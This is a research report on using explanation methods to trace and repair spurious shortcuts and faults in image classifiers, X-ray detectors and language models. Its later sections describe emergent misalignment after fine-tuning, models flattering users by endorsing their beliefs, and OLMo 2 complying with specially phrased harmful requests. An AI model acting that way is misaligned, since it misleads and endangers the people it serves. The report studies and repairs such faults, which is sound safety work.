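PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs showing twenty kinds of object, and computer-vision researchers used it for years to compare classifiers. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two models on it. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that feeds statistics of small image patches to a linear model. The other was a deep neural network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. They were compared by average precision, which measures how consistently a model ranks pictures that contain an object above pictures that don't. The network scored higher overall, with a mean of 72.12 percent against 59.99, but the scores for horses were nearly the same, at 81.60 and 80.45.

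For horses, the network's heat maps highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where a small line of text credited the source of the picture. The researchers checked the data and found such tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures in both the training and test sets, all from one horse-themed website. This is almost exactly the watermark fault Adebayo imagined, and the test score didn't reveal it for the same reason.

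To confirm the fault, Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse picture. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. They then pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a meadow, and the classifier detected a horse. The second edit is important because removing the tag could have affected the result by damaging the picture, whereas adding text cannot make a car look like a horse. Across the test set, the classifier recognised a considerably larger share of horses with a tag than without one.

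### How layer-wise relevance propagation works

The researchers made these heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a model's output among the parts of the input by working backwards through the layers. It starts with the output score and treats it as the "relevance" of the output neuron. Each neuron then hands its relevance down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

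Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j in the layer above, typically the activation of i times the weight of the connection. If a neuron with relevance 6 received contributions of 2 and 1, it passes relevance of 4 and 2 to the neurons below. The relevance of a neuron that feeds several others is the sum of what it receives from each. Total relevance is preserved at every step, so the pixel scores sum to the output f(x).

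A fixed total can be divided in many ways, and the basic formula can produce very large scores when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If the two contributions are 2 and −1.9, they sum to 0.1, and a relevance of 6 turns into scores of 120 and −114. Practical versions avoid this by adding a small number to the denominator or by treating positive and negative contributions separately. Another variant, the "flat" rule, spreads a neuron's relevance evenly over its inputs.

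Lapuschkin and colleagues used different LRP rules for their two models. The flat rule, used in the last step for the Fisher vector classifier, was bound to produce coarser maps than the network's, so some of the difference between the two sets of maps may come from the method and not from the models. This does not weaken the finding about the tag, because the researchers could test it without LRP by cutting the tag out of images and pasting it in.

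### SpRAy: inspecting groups of heat maps

Someone who looks at heat maps one at a time can easily miss a fault. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that a map may look acceptable only because that picture did not contain the spurious signal. If a fifth of the horse pictures have a tag, the chance that ten random ones all lack it is about 11 percent. If only one picture in a hundred has a tag, someone who looks at a hundred maps has a 37 percent chance of never seeing it.

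Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heat maps so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of every picture. A program computes a map for each picture in a class, shrinks it (to a 20-by-20 grid in their experiments), and links it to the most similar maps. It uses these links to build the matrix L = D − W, where W has a 1 for every linked pair and D lists each map's number of links. L has one eigenvalue of zero for every group with no links to the rest, so its eigenvalues indicate how many groups there are.

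Suppose there are six maps, three highlighting a tag and three highlighting a horse, and each map is linked only to the other two of its kind. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, so there are two groups. Real groups are rarely so separate. If one tag map is also linked to one horse map, the second eigenvalue rises from 0 to about 0.44, but the next is still 3. The program uses such a jump, called an eigengap, to determine how many groups to show. (For PASCAL VOC, the researchers used a normalised version of L.) A person then looks at each group and decides what its maps have in common.

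SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's maps for horse pictures into four groups. The maps in one group highlighted a horse and rider, and those in another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The maps in the last two groups highlighted the source tag, with one group for upright pictures and one for wide pictures. This was a test with a known answer, because the researchers had already found the tag by inspecting maps by hand, in work that goes back to Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*.

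The deep network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had filled the empty strips beside each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edge. For photographs of aeroplanes, this usually produced smooth bands of blue. SpRAy revealed a group of aeroplane pictures whose maps highlighted these bands. The researchers had missed this pattern when they went through maps for all twenty classes by hand.

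They tested the finding by filling the strips in other ways. Every alternative lowered the average "aeroplane" score for pictures of aeroplanes. Random noise lowered it most, while sky-blue strips lowered it less than cropping the picture did. In pictures of other things, strips of a suitable plain colour raised the score, particularly at the top and bottom, where sky would be. The network did not depend mainly on the strips, since it also responded to the aeroplanes themselves. Even so, the strips' effect on the score was a fault in a model that had looked sound in the horse comparison.

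A heat map can also correct the impression given by a black-box test, as in the case of the hurdles. Both models recognised horses better in pictures with hurdles, which suggests that both relied on the hurdles. However, the network's maps highlighted the horse in mid-jump and the rider's knees. Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded that the network relied on the horse itself, rather than on the hurdles or the tall, narrow shape of a horse photographed from the front in mid-jump, although both were associated with better scores. They did not edit the hurdles out to check, so this conclusion has less support than the one about the tag.

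*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* extended SpRAy to larger collections by plotting the groups in two dimensions for a person to inspect. Delzer and Bender used SpRAy in 2026 to sort pictures by whether they contained a spurious signal, and found that it worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few pictures broke the pattern. That is a serious weakness for repair, because if nearly all horse pictures have a tag, the few without one are those an engineer most needs to find.

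### COVID-19 detectors that recognised the hospital

In 2020, many groups reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. To examine such systems, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained their own networks in the same way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021). The 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 came from a single American hospital, and the 408 with COVID-19 came from figures in scientific papers and from websites. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly, even if it had nothing to do with the disease.

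The networks did well on held-out X-rays from these sources but lost half their performance on X-rays from Spain's Valencia region. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did well on their own data and poorly elsewhere, even though the positive and negative X-rays came from the same region. The researchers considered other explanations for this gap, but it also appeared in simpler models and remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

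They then used heat maps to look for the signals responsible. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, which differed in style between the sources. Others highlighted arrows, the edges of the picture, or the outline of the heart. Apart from the lungs, radiologists don't normally look at any of these for signs of COVID-19.

DeGrave and colleagues also used input synthesis. They trained generative adversarial networks to redraw negative X-rays so that they resembled positive ones, and the reverse. The redrawn images had cloudier or clearer lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they often also had altered borders and added or missing side markers. Such images show how the two collections differ, but a detector may not rely on those differences. However, the detectors reliably assigned the redrawn images to the new class,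 so the changes included most of what the detectors relied on.

To test individual signals, the researchers swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The marker more common in positive X-rays raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of an X-ray also raised the odds, which suggests that the detectors relied on how the patient was positioned.

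In this case, black-box testing at other hospitals showed a drop in performance, and the explanations helped to identify what was wrong. They also helped to find spurious signals that are the same in every hospital, which testing elsewhere may not reveal. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections, and differences in positioning carried over as well. Part of the performance that remained in Spain may therefore have been spurious too. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the drop and these signals and did not measure it directly.

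The fault probably did little harm. Imaging Technology News reported that several hospitals had installed at least one of the criticised systems, COVID-Net, but that nobody knew whether they used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was "rare or nonexistent" because doctors had a laboratory test.

### When heat maps do not reveal the signal

A tag or a side marker is easy to recognise on a heat map because it occupies one place. Sharpness belongs to the whole picture, so a heat map has no particular place to highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a study from 2023, used networks as "detectives" for single properties of an X-ray, such as its sharpness or contrast. The networks could distinguish positive from negative pictures by these properties alone in COVIDx, an open collection that computer scientists had assembled,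 but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally believe nobody can tell from an X-ray. The networks reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, including X-rays from other institutions. AUC is the probability that a model gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The networks reached 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

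Gichoya and colleagues could not find out what the networks relied on to predict race. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, the patients' diagnoses reached at most 0.61, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and build reached 0.65. Removing information about bone density barely changed the networks' performance. The networks still worked when any one of nine squares of the image was missing, and in most cases they did almost as well with a single square as with the whole image, so the signal was not confined to one area.

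The researchers also covered the regions that heat maps had highlighted. The AUC fell, but never below 0.67. The highlighted regions may therefore have contained part of the signal, although the covering itself could also have lowered the AUC. The researchers did not find a feature they could name from the maps, so they had nothing to remove from the data.

These networks were trained to recognise race, so doing so was not a fault in the sense of this report. But a network trained to diagnose disease could use the same signal, and an engineer who studied its heat maps might never notice. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* examined ultrasound videos of the heart and found that networks predicted age and sex well but race much less accurately. Their limited success with race seemed to come from known differences between the groups of patients. That does not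 explain the X-ray results, but it is a reason not to assume that every medical image contains the same hidden signal.

### Models that other models build on

The horse classifier and the COVID-19 detectors learned from labelled pictures. Many newer systems start from a network that learned general features without labels, which engineers then adapt to their own tasks. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) used methods based on LRP and reported that spurious signals are widespread in these networks too. A single fault in a shared network can spread to many products. If the network responds strongly to source tags, a photo tagger and a product search that use it may both have the fault, and neither team will find the cause in its own training data.

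Large networks also have too many internal features for a person to examine one by one. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), Dreyer and colleagues proposed a way to search them. Their method passes the data most relevant to each neuron through a second, general-purpose model to produce a vector that represents the neuron. An engineer can then search the vectors for a concept such as "watermark", compare the concepts in two networks, or trace a neuron back to the data and forward to the predictions. They present this as a way to analyse a network without human involvement.

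This would remove much of the labour that SpRAy still requires, since a person has to look at every group. But the results would then depend on the second model, which can also be wrong. CLIP, a model of the kind that might be used here, responds strongly to stray text in pictures. A search also works best for a signal that the engineer already suspects, and before 2015 few people would have thought to search a horse classifier for source tags.

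### What case reports can and cannot show

The horse and X-ray cases prove that people can use heat maps to find real faults, but they do not show how often this works. Suppose that a hundred classifiers each rely on a spurious signal. Researchers might publish more reports if engineers used heat maps to find ninety of these faults than if they found ten, but each report would be similarly convincing. Engineers who saw nothing suspicious and released a faulty model have nothing to publish, and may never learn of the fault. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review from January 2026, lists spurious signals from computer vision, medical imaging, language models and other fields. The list shows that the problem is common, but it cannot include faults that everyone missed.

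People do miss faults, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they overlooked the aeroplane strips until they used SpRAy. The reports contain even less information about false alarms. Researchers rarely state how many odd-looking maps they followed up without finding a fault, which an engineer would need to know to plan her time.

The maps also look clearer in hindsight. The bright corner is obvious to a reader who knows about the source tag, but anyone else sees one such map among many that highlight fences, grass and riders. According to *Chemical and biological language models in molecular design* (2024), researchers have often identified Clever Hans effects only in retrospect. In one of its examples, networks seemed to have learned how drug molecules bind to proteins, but later control calculations and explanations indicated that they had largely memorised the molecules. The often-cited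 classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow doesn't count as a discovery either, since its makers had trained it to do so for an experiment.

These reports seldom compare heat maps with a simpler method, such as looking through the pictures. Someone who looked carefully at fifty horse pictures would have found about ten source tags. But researchers used the collection for years without noticing them, so the maps evidently drew attention to something people tend to ignore.

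The case reports justify trying heat maps on a photo app. An engineer can look through some groups of maps in an afternoon and test anything suspicious with a few image edits, and if she misses a fault, users will probably complain. A hospital that wants to rely on an X-ray detector needs to know how many faults the same search would miss. Researchers can measure this only if they know the faults beforehand, for example because they planted a hospital tag in the training pictures.

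## Reports of faults traced and repaired in language models

In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook based on a course at the University of Tübingen, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) wrote that they had "yet to see" a successful use of explanations for debugging, by which they meant identifying spurious correlations and then fixing them. They thought it unclear how to help an engineer fix a general problem with a model.

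In promising benchmark tests, researchers who knew in advance which labels were wrong ranked the training images by self-influence, a measure of how much each example contributes to its own loss. Mislabelled images tended to rank near the top, because few other examples support a wrong label, and correcting them raised accuracy. Mucsányi and colleagues note that this works only if wrong labels are rare and unsystematic. If thousands of examples share the same mistake, they support one another and none stands out.

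Two later reports on language models are relevant to the textbook's conclusion. In one, OpenAI researchers searched for the internal features that caused bad answers. In the other, researchers traced a fault in an open model to its training data, changed the data and retrained the model.

### Scoring latents by their effect on an answer

Fine-tuning a language model (training it further) on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong health advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects too. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a team at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare models before and after such fine-tuning and find the latents whose activation had changed most. Because steering takes a lot of compute, they tested only these latents, steering with each one and having a language model grade the resulting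 answers.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that the latents that changed most between the two models may not cause the bad behaviour, so the shortlist may miss the ones that do. The comparison also requires two closely related models, one with the fault and one without. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore developed a score that needs only the faulty model and estimates how removing a latent's contribution would affect an answer.

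At token t of the prompt (a token is a word or part of one), a middle layer of the network holds a vector of activations aₜ. Latent i has a direction dᵢ, and the product aₜ · dᵢ measures how far the activations point that way. In mean ablation, the researcher replaces this product with its average over many prompts, ā · dᵢ, and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. The log-loss L of a completion is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. If L rises after the ablation, the completion has become less probable, so the latent was contributing to it.

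Each latent would need its own run of the model, and OpenAI's autoencoders typically have two million latents. For the 70 completions in the first case study, that would mean at least 140 million runs. Dupre la Tour and Mossing instead approximate the change in L with a first-order Taylor expansion, which multiplies the slope of L by the distance moved. If gₜ is the gradient of L with respect to the activations, the score is

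δᵢₜ = −(gₜ · dᵢ) × ((aₜ − ā) · dᵢ)

One backward pass per completion gives the gradient at every token, and scoring each latent then takes only two vector multiplications. Suppose a latent's projection is 3, its average is 1, and L falls by 0.2 for each unit the projection increases. The score is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so ablating the latent should raise L by about 0.4 and cut the completion's probability by about a third. A second latent with a steeper slope of −0.5 would score 0 if its projection equaled its average. Increasing it could make the completion more probable, but it did nothing to produce this one. The gradient alone would have ranked the second latent higher.

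A latent can score high without having anything to do with the fault. For example, a latent for medical vocabulary may raise the probability of any answer to a medical question, good or bad. Dupre la Tour and Mossing sample a bad and a good completion of the same prompt and subtract the latent's score for the good one from its score for the bad one. If the medical latent scores 0.5 for both, it gets 0, while a latent for aggressive language that scores 0.4 for the bad completion and −0.1 for the good one gets 0.5. They average the scores over the tokens of the prompt and the differences over many pairs. Averaging reduces the noise from particular words, but it is harder to do with heat maps because the same pixel means something different in every picture.

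The approximation works only if the slope stays roughly constant between the latent's present value and its average. It fails on a plateau, as the gradient did for the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2. If a latent is so active that the bad answer is already almost certain, reducing it slightly has almost no effect, so its score is near zero even if removing it altogether would prevent the answer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing mention integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation as possible refinements, but used the simple score. Their ranking can therefore miss an important latent, and they needed a separate test for the ones it found.

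### Two case studies at OpenAI

The researchers deliberately made their first model faulty by fine-tuning it to give inaccurate health information, and it became broadly misaligned. They collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned completions and kept the 100 latents with the largest difference in score. They labelled each latent using the output words that its direction most promotes, and many of these words fitted the fault. They labelled the top latent "outrage" and others "fraudulent", "hypocrisy" and "immoral".

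The researchers used steering as a separate causal test. They suppressed each of the 100 latents in the misaligned model to see whether it behaved better, and activated each one in a separate, well-behaved model to see whether it behaved worse. GPT-5 graded the new completions. Compared with the 100 latents whose activation differed most between the two models, more of these latents changed the behaviour, in either direction, and their average effect was larger.

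The second model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. The researchers don't say how it acquired this behavior. They again selected 100 latents, using 148 pairs of completions, and these also did better in the steering tests than the latents chosen by activation difference.

The same latent came first in both rankings. Of the latents tested, it also had the strongest steering effect toward each fault, increasing misalignment by 53 percent and undesirable validation by 40 percent. (These are presumably percentage points, since the model steered toward misalignment had shown none before.) Among web texts, heated political arguments activate the latent most, and steering with it produces aggressive and often violent rhetoric. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature.

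Flattering a user and giving malicious advice surprisingly share a leading latent, and an engineer who knew this might look for a common source in the data. But the steering figures show the latent's effect when someone turns it up, which may be larger than its effect in the faulty model. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) provide evidence of this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering a single latent in a well-behaved Gemma 3 model produced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time, whereas fine-tuning the model on harmful advice had produced them at most 35 percent of the time.

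Vetter and colleagues' study also supports the criticism of activation differences. In four open models, they took the latents whose activation rose most after harmful fine-tuning and picked 126 whose descriptions seemed relevant. Only 25 of these induced misalignment when steered, and a latent's rank did not predict the size of its effect. Randomly chosen latents from the same ranking had almost no effect, so choosing latents by their descriptions helped. The study did not test the attribution score, so it doesn't independently confirm that the score works better.

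Suppressing a latent in the faulty model is closer to what a debugger wants, but it still doesn't show where the fault came from. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a companion study from December 2025, the most effective repair came from a latent that is most active at the start of the assistant's replies and whose activation had fallen during the harmful fine-tuning. Increasing it brought misalignment below 1 percent in all the misaligned models without making their answers incoherent, as all the other repairing latents did. Yet many of the best latents for repair had only a limited ability to make a good model misaligned when suppressed. Vetter and colleagues found the reverse in two of their models, where the latents that induced the most misalignment failed to repair it across subjects.

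### Tracing weakened refusals to training data

In preference training, engineers give a model prompts with two responses each, one accepted and one rejected, and adjust its parameters to make the accepted response more probable relative to the rejected one. AllenAI, the developer of the open model OLMo 2, used 378,341 such pairs. For each prompt, it collected responses from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. It then marked the highest-graded response as accepted and a random one of the others as rejected.

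Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found that preference training unintentionally weakened refusals in the seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. After the training, the model complied with some harmful requests that it had refused before, if they were phrased in a certain way. It still refused the plain versions, so a test that used only those would have missed the fault. The researchers collected 100 responses to each of 120 prompts from real conversations. A language model judged 7.63 percent of the responses harmful, compared with almost none before preference training. This judge agreed with a human on about 91 percent of a sample of 500 responses.

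AllenAI publishes its preference data and the checkpoint (the saved parameters) from just before preference training, so Xiao and Aranguri could test a suspected cause by changing the data and training again. To decide which pairs to change, they represented both the fault and each training pair as a direction in the earlier checkpoint's activations. For a prompt p to which the earlier checkpoint gives response r₀ and the later one gives r₁, the behaviour vector is

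v = ā(p, r₁) − ā(p, r₀)

where ā is the average activation at one layer over the tokens of the response, when the earlier checkpoint reads the prompt followed by that response. For a training pair with prompt q, accepted response r⁺ and rejected response r⁻, the datapoint vector is

w = ā(q, r⁺) − ā(q, r⁻)

The behaviour vector describes how the model's answer changed, and the datapoint vector describes the change the pair encourages. The score of a pair is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, v · w / (‖v‖ ‖w‖), which ranges from −1 to 1.

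Suppose activations had only two numbers, one for compliance and one for length, and the behaviour vector were (2, 1). A pair whose accepted response is more compliant and somewhat longer, with vector (4, 2), would score 1. A pair whose accepted response refuses, with vector (−2, −1), would score −1. A pair that differs only in length, with vector (0, 3), would still score about 0.45, although it has nothing to do with refusals. The score measures resemblance and, unlike influence functions, does not estimate how much the model would change if the pair were absent.

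Xiao and Aranguri generated 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 that showed the fault most cleanly, where only the later checkpoint complied, and only when the request had the special phrasing. They averaged the 150 behaviour vectors into one. To check this vector, they used it to steer the earlier checkpoint. The rate of harmful responses rose from 0 to 29 percent on the 120 specially phrased prompts and hardly changed on the plain versions. They also used steering to choose the layer.

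Most of the highest-scoring training pairs involved harmful requests where the accepted response complied and the rejected one refused. Self-influence is likely to miss systematic labelling mistakes like this one. Other pairs in the same data were labelled the opposite way, with refusals accepted and compliance rejected.

### Retraining without the suspect examples

To test whether these pairs caused the fault, the researchers removed the highest-ranked ones, or swapped their accepted and rejected responses, and repeated the preference training from the earlier checkpoint. They did the same with pairs selected in three other ways. The first selection was random. The second used LESS, a method that favours training pairs whose gradients resemble those of examples of the fault. The third used a language model to rate the toxicity of both responses, and ranked pairs by how much more toxic the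 accepted response was than the rejected one. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses after each retraining. With the unchanged data, it was 7.63 percent.

| How the pairs were chosen | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Swap 3,000 | Swap 12,000 | Swap 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| Gradient method | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
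| Activation vectors | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Language-model judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs that the activation vectors ranked highest, about 8 percent of the data, reduced the harmful rate by 63 percent. Swapping their labels instead reduced it by 78 percent. Removing 30,000 random pairs reduced it by only 13 percent.

The swap is harder to interpret, because swapping 30,000 random pairs also reduced the rate, by 35 percent. Some of the 78 percent reduction may therefore have come from disturbing the preference training in general. Swapping also lowered the share of correct answers on a test of school mathematics from 72.5 to about 68 percent and made the model refuse more harmless requests. Random swaps did about the same damage, so the choice of pairs did not cause it. After removal, mathematics scores stayed about the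 same and refusals of harmless requests rose slightly.

The activation vectors clearly led only in the largest interventions. With 3,000 pairs swapped, they led by only about a third of a percentage point. With 3,000 pairs removed, both the judge and the gradient method had lower harmful rates. With 12,000 removed, the gradient method was still slightly ahead, and with 12,000 swapped, the activation vectors did worse than random choice. An engineer who wants to discard as little data as possible might prefer the judge, which reached 3.48 percent by removing 3,000 pairs, while the activation vectors needed 30,000 to reach 2.86 percent.

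Small differences in the table may also be noise. Removing 12,000 random pairs gave 8.18 percent and removing 30,000 gave 6.67 percent, a gap larger than the stated margins of error of about half a point. Those margins account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs.

The researchers also report that ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with the activation vectors, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the judge. In its own account of the study, *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Goodfire says the tenfold saving applies "once trained", meaning after someone has built the behaviour vector. To find the 150 suitable requests, Xiao and Aranguri sampled 100 responses to each of the 8,000 candidates, with and without the special phrasing, from both checkpoints. A language model then had to score these 3.2 million responses, about four times as many as the judge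 had to rate in the training data. At the judge's cost per response, this step alone would have cost about $2,100. The gradient method also needs this step because it used the same 150 requests, but the judge doesn't.

Aranguri works at Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in showing that activations are useful for debugging. The study still reports the results in which rival methods did better. The data and checkpoints are public, so others can repeat the retraining, which they can't do with OpenAI's models.

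### Removing whole sources of data

Some of the 20 models that wrote the responses contributed more than others to the top of the ranking. For each model, Xiao and Aranguri calculated what share of its accepted responses appeared among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. They then removed every pair containing a response from any of the four worst models by this measure and trained again. The best result, a harmful rate of 1.17 percent, came from a variant that compares each pair with each of the 150 behaviour vectors separately and takes the highest similarity. The reduction was 84 percent according to Goodfire and 85 percent according to the paper.

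This repair is practical, because a developer can stop using a supplier more easily than it can inspect 378,341 pairs, but it is also imprecise. The four models had written about 93,000 of the accepted responses, a quarter of the total, and the removal also took out pairs in which they had written only the rejected response. The researchers compared the result with training on all the data, but not with removing four randomly chosen models.

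Each ranking method also picked a different set of four models, and removing any one of these sets reduced the harmful rate to between about 1.2 and 3.3 percent. So no single set of examples is responsible for the fault. An engineer who sees the rate fall after removing some data has found a cause, but she may have left in other data that would produce the same fault in the next model.

### How the fault came to light

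Xiao and Aranguri also propose a way to find faults that nobody has thought of. They compute a behaviour vector for each of several hundred ordinary prompts and a datapoint vector for each of several hundred training pairs. A program then groups prompts and pairs with similar patterns of cosine scores, and a person reads the groups. One group showed that preference training had taught OLMo 2 to use more bold type, and another showed that the training had made its replies to short greetings longer. Separate measurements confirmed both changes. Another group showed that the model had begun to comply with harmful requests.

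The paper reports that this method surfaced the fault that the researchers later repaired. In the company's more cautious account, they explain that they first noticed the fault because the prompts in a collection of user conversations had a very specific format, and they don't claim that the grouping alone would have rediscovered it. For this fault, the study is therefore much better evidence for tracing a cause than for discovering a problem. When the researchers applied the grouping to the newer OLMo 3, it pointed to another kind of request for which preference training had raised the rate of harmful responses from 39 to 70 percent. They confirmed the increase by sampling but did not report a repair.

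An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, investigated this fault with a pair of networks, one that describes an activation in words and one that reconstructs the activation from the description. The descriptions suggested that the model had classed the user early on, from slight cues, as a non-native English speaker. In one conversation that included the word "vodka", the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word appeared. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", which suggests that the fault did not depend on that word.

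This made the researchers suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in its original language. They searched the data and found such examples. They say this corroborates their hypothesis, while Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a summary for a wider audience, says that the data caused the fault. The researchers' more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because they do not report retraining the model without the examples.

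Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of this kind also contain many false claims about the text the model has just read, and they advise users to look for recurring themes. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that a pair of networks that started from implausible descriptions could reconstruct activations almost as well as a pair that started from plausible ones, although 99.3 percent of the first pair's statements were implausible. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a description is true. In the Claude case, the description mattered less once the researchers had found the malformed examples, which anyone with access to the data could check.

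### What counts as a cause and what counts as a fix

Dupre la Tour and Mossing count a latent as a cause if steering with it changes the behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri test training examples by checking whether the fault becomes rarer in a model trained without them. Suppose a chatbot has learned to flatter its users from bad training examples. Steering against a latent for flattery may stop the flattery in that model, but the next model trained on the same data may flatter too. Removing the examples protects the next model, but it takes a full training run and doesn't show what changed inside the network.

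*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) similarly distinguishes a description that fits a misaligned model from a cause that someone can keep out of a model. It also notes that steering against a trait at a single layer during training does not always prevent the model from acquiring it.

Vetter and colleagues tried to trace latents to training data by looking for the documents that activated them most. They searched a million web pages from an open collection, because the developers of their models had not released the real training data. The latents behind misalignment responded to stories about villains, domination and manipulation. But models fine-tuned on these human-written documents did not become coherently misaligned. Models fine-tuned on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same documents did, giving misaligned answers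 in up to 10 percent of cases. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their link between documents and latents is only a correlation. To test it, they would have needed to train a model from scratch without the documents, which they could not afford.

The two approaches also offer different repairs. A developer could apply steering while the model runs, without retraining it, but would need to know what else the steering changes. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used steering to test causes and did not present a repaired model for release. Xiao and Aranguri did produce retrained models. They identified an unplanned fault, changed its apparent cause, compared the result with random changes, and checked for side effects on mathematics, instruction-following and unnecessary refusals. Their work meets Mucsányi and colleagues' definition of debugging, so it is an exception to that group's 2023 verdict.

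The repair may not have needed an explanation of the model. The judge used only the training responses, not OLMo 2's activations or gradients, and it had the best result when the researchers removed 3,000 pairs. This worked because the researchers could describe the fault in words, and "toxic" was close enough. Activation vectors may be more useful when an engineer can collect examples of a fault but can't describe it, though the study did not test this.

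How much the repair helps depends on who uses the model. If a chatbot answers in the wrong language 2.86 percent of the time instead of 7.63 percent, users will be annoyed less than half as often. They won't keep trying to get the wrong language, but someone who wants a harmful answer can keep trying to get one. If each attempt succeeded independently at these average rates, the probability of at least one harmful response in 35 attempts would be 94 percent before the repair and 64 percent after it.

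## Tests of explanations on image models with planted faults

To measure how many faults the case reports leave out, experimenters plant faults in models, so they know in advance what is wrong. Julius Adebayo and his colleagues ran two large studies of this kind, in 2020 and 2022, and the tools performed poorly in both.

### What planting a fault makes possible

An experimenter plants a spurious signal, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray, in the training pictures of one class and trains a network on the result. She then has to check that the network relies on the tag, because it may have learned to recognise the bones instead. If it relies on the tag, a correct explanation has to highlight it, and she can score each explanation method by how closely its output matches that answer. She can also train a second network on the same pictures without the tag. If a method highlights the tag for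 this network too, that is a false alarm.

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues planted faults in the training data, the parameters and the inputs, the three places where faults can arise. To study faults in the training data, they used a small network that distinguished birds from dogs with 94 percent accuracy after training on 8,600 photographs. They compared 15 ways of calculating input attributions, including gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

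### Backgrounds, wrong labels and unfamiliar inputs

To create the spurious signal, the researchers pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network trained on these pictures could tell skies from bamboo forests with 97 percent accuracy even when no animal was present, so it had learned the backgrounds.

The researchers scored the heat maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the patterns of light and dark in two pictures and equals 1 if they are identical. Random noise scored almost 0. Most of the methods responded to the planted background. Against a mask that puts all the importance on the background and none on the animal, 13 of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. The researchers also weighted this mask by each method's own heat map for the background without the animal. All 15 methods scored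 between 0.78 and 0.98 against the weighted mask, but this test is easier to pass because it partly compares each method with itself. The VarGrad method, for example, scored 0.98 against the weighted mask and only 0.075 against the plain one.

Heat maps were much less useful for finding wrong labels. The researchers flipped 10 percent of the labels, retrained the network, and compared its map for a mislabelled picture with the map from a network that had learned the correct label. The maps' similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, so an engineer would see little difference. This makes sense because a heat map shows which part of the picture mattered, and in a picture of a bird, that part can be the bird whether the network has learned to call it a bird or a dog.

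Training-data attribution did better in a small trial with 50 examples. When the researchers ranked the training pictures by self-influence, they had to check 11 percent of them on average to find a mislabelled one. A random order would require checking about 50 percent, and a perfect ranking about 5 percent if a tenth of the labels were wrong.

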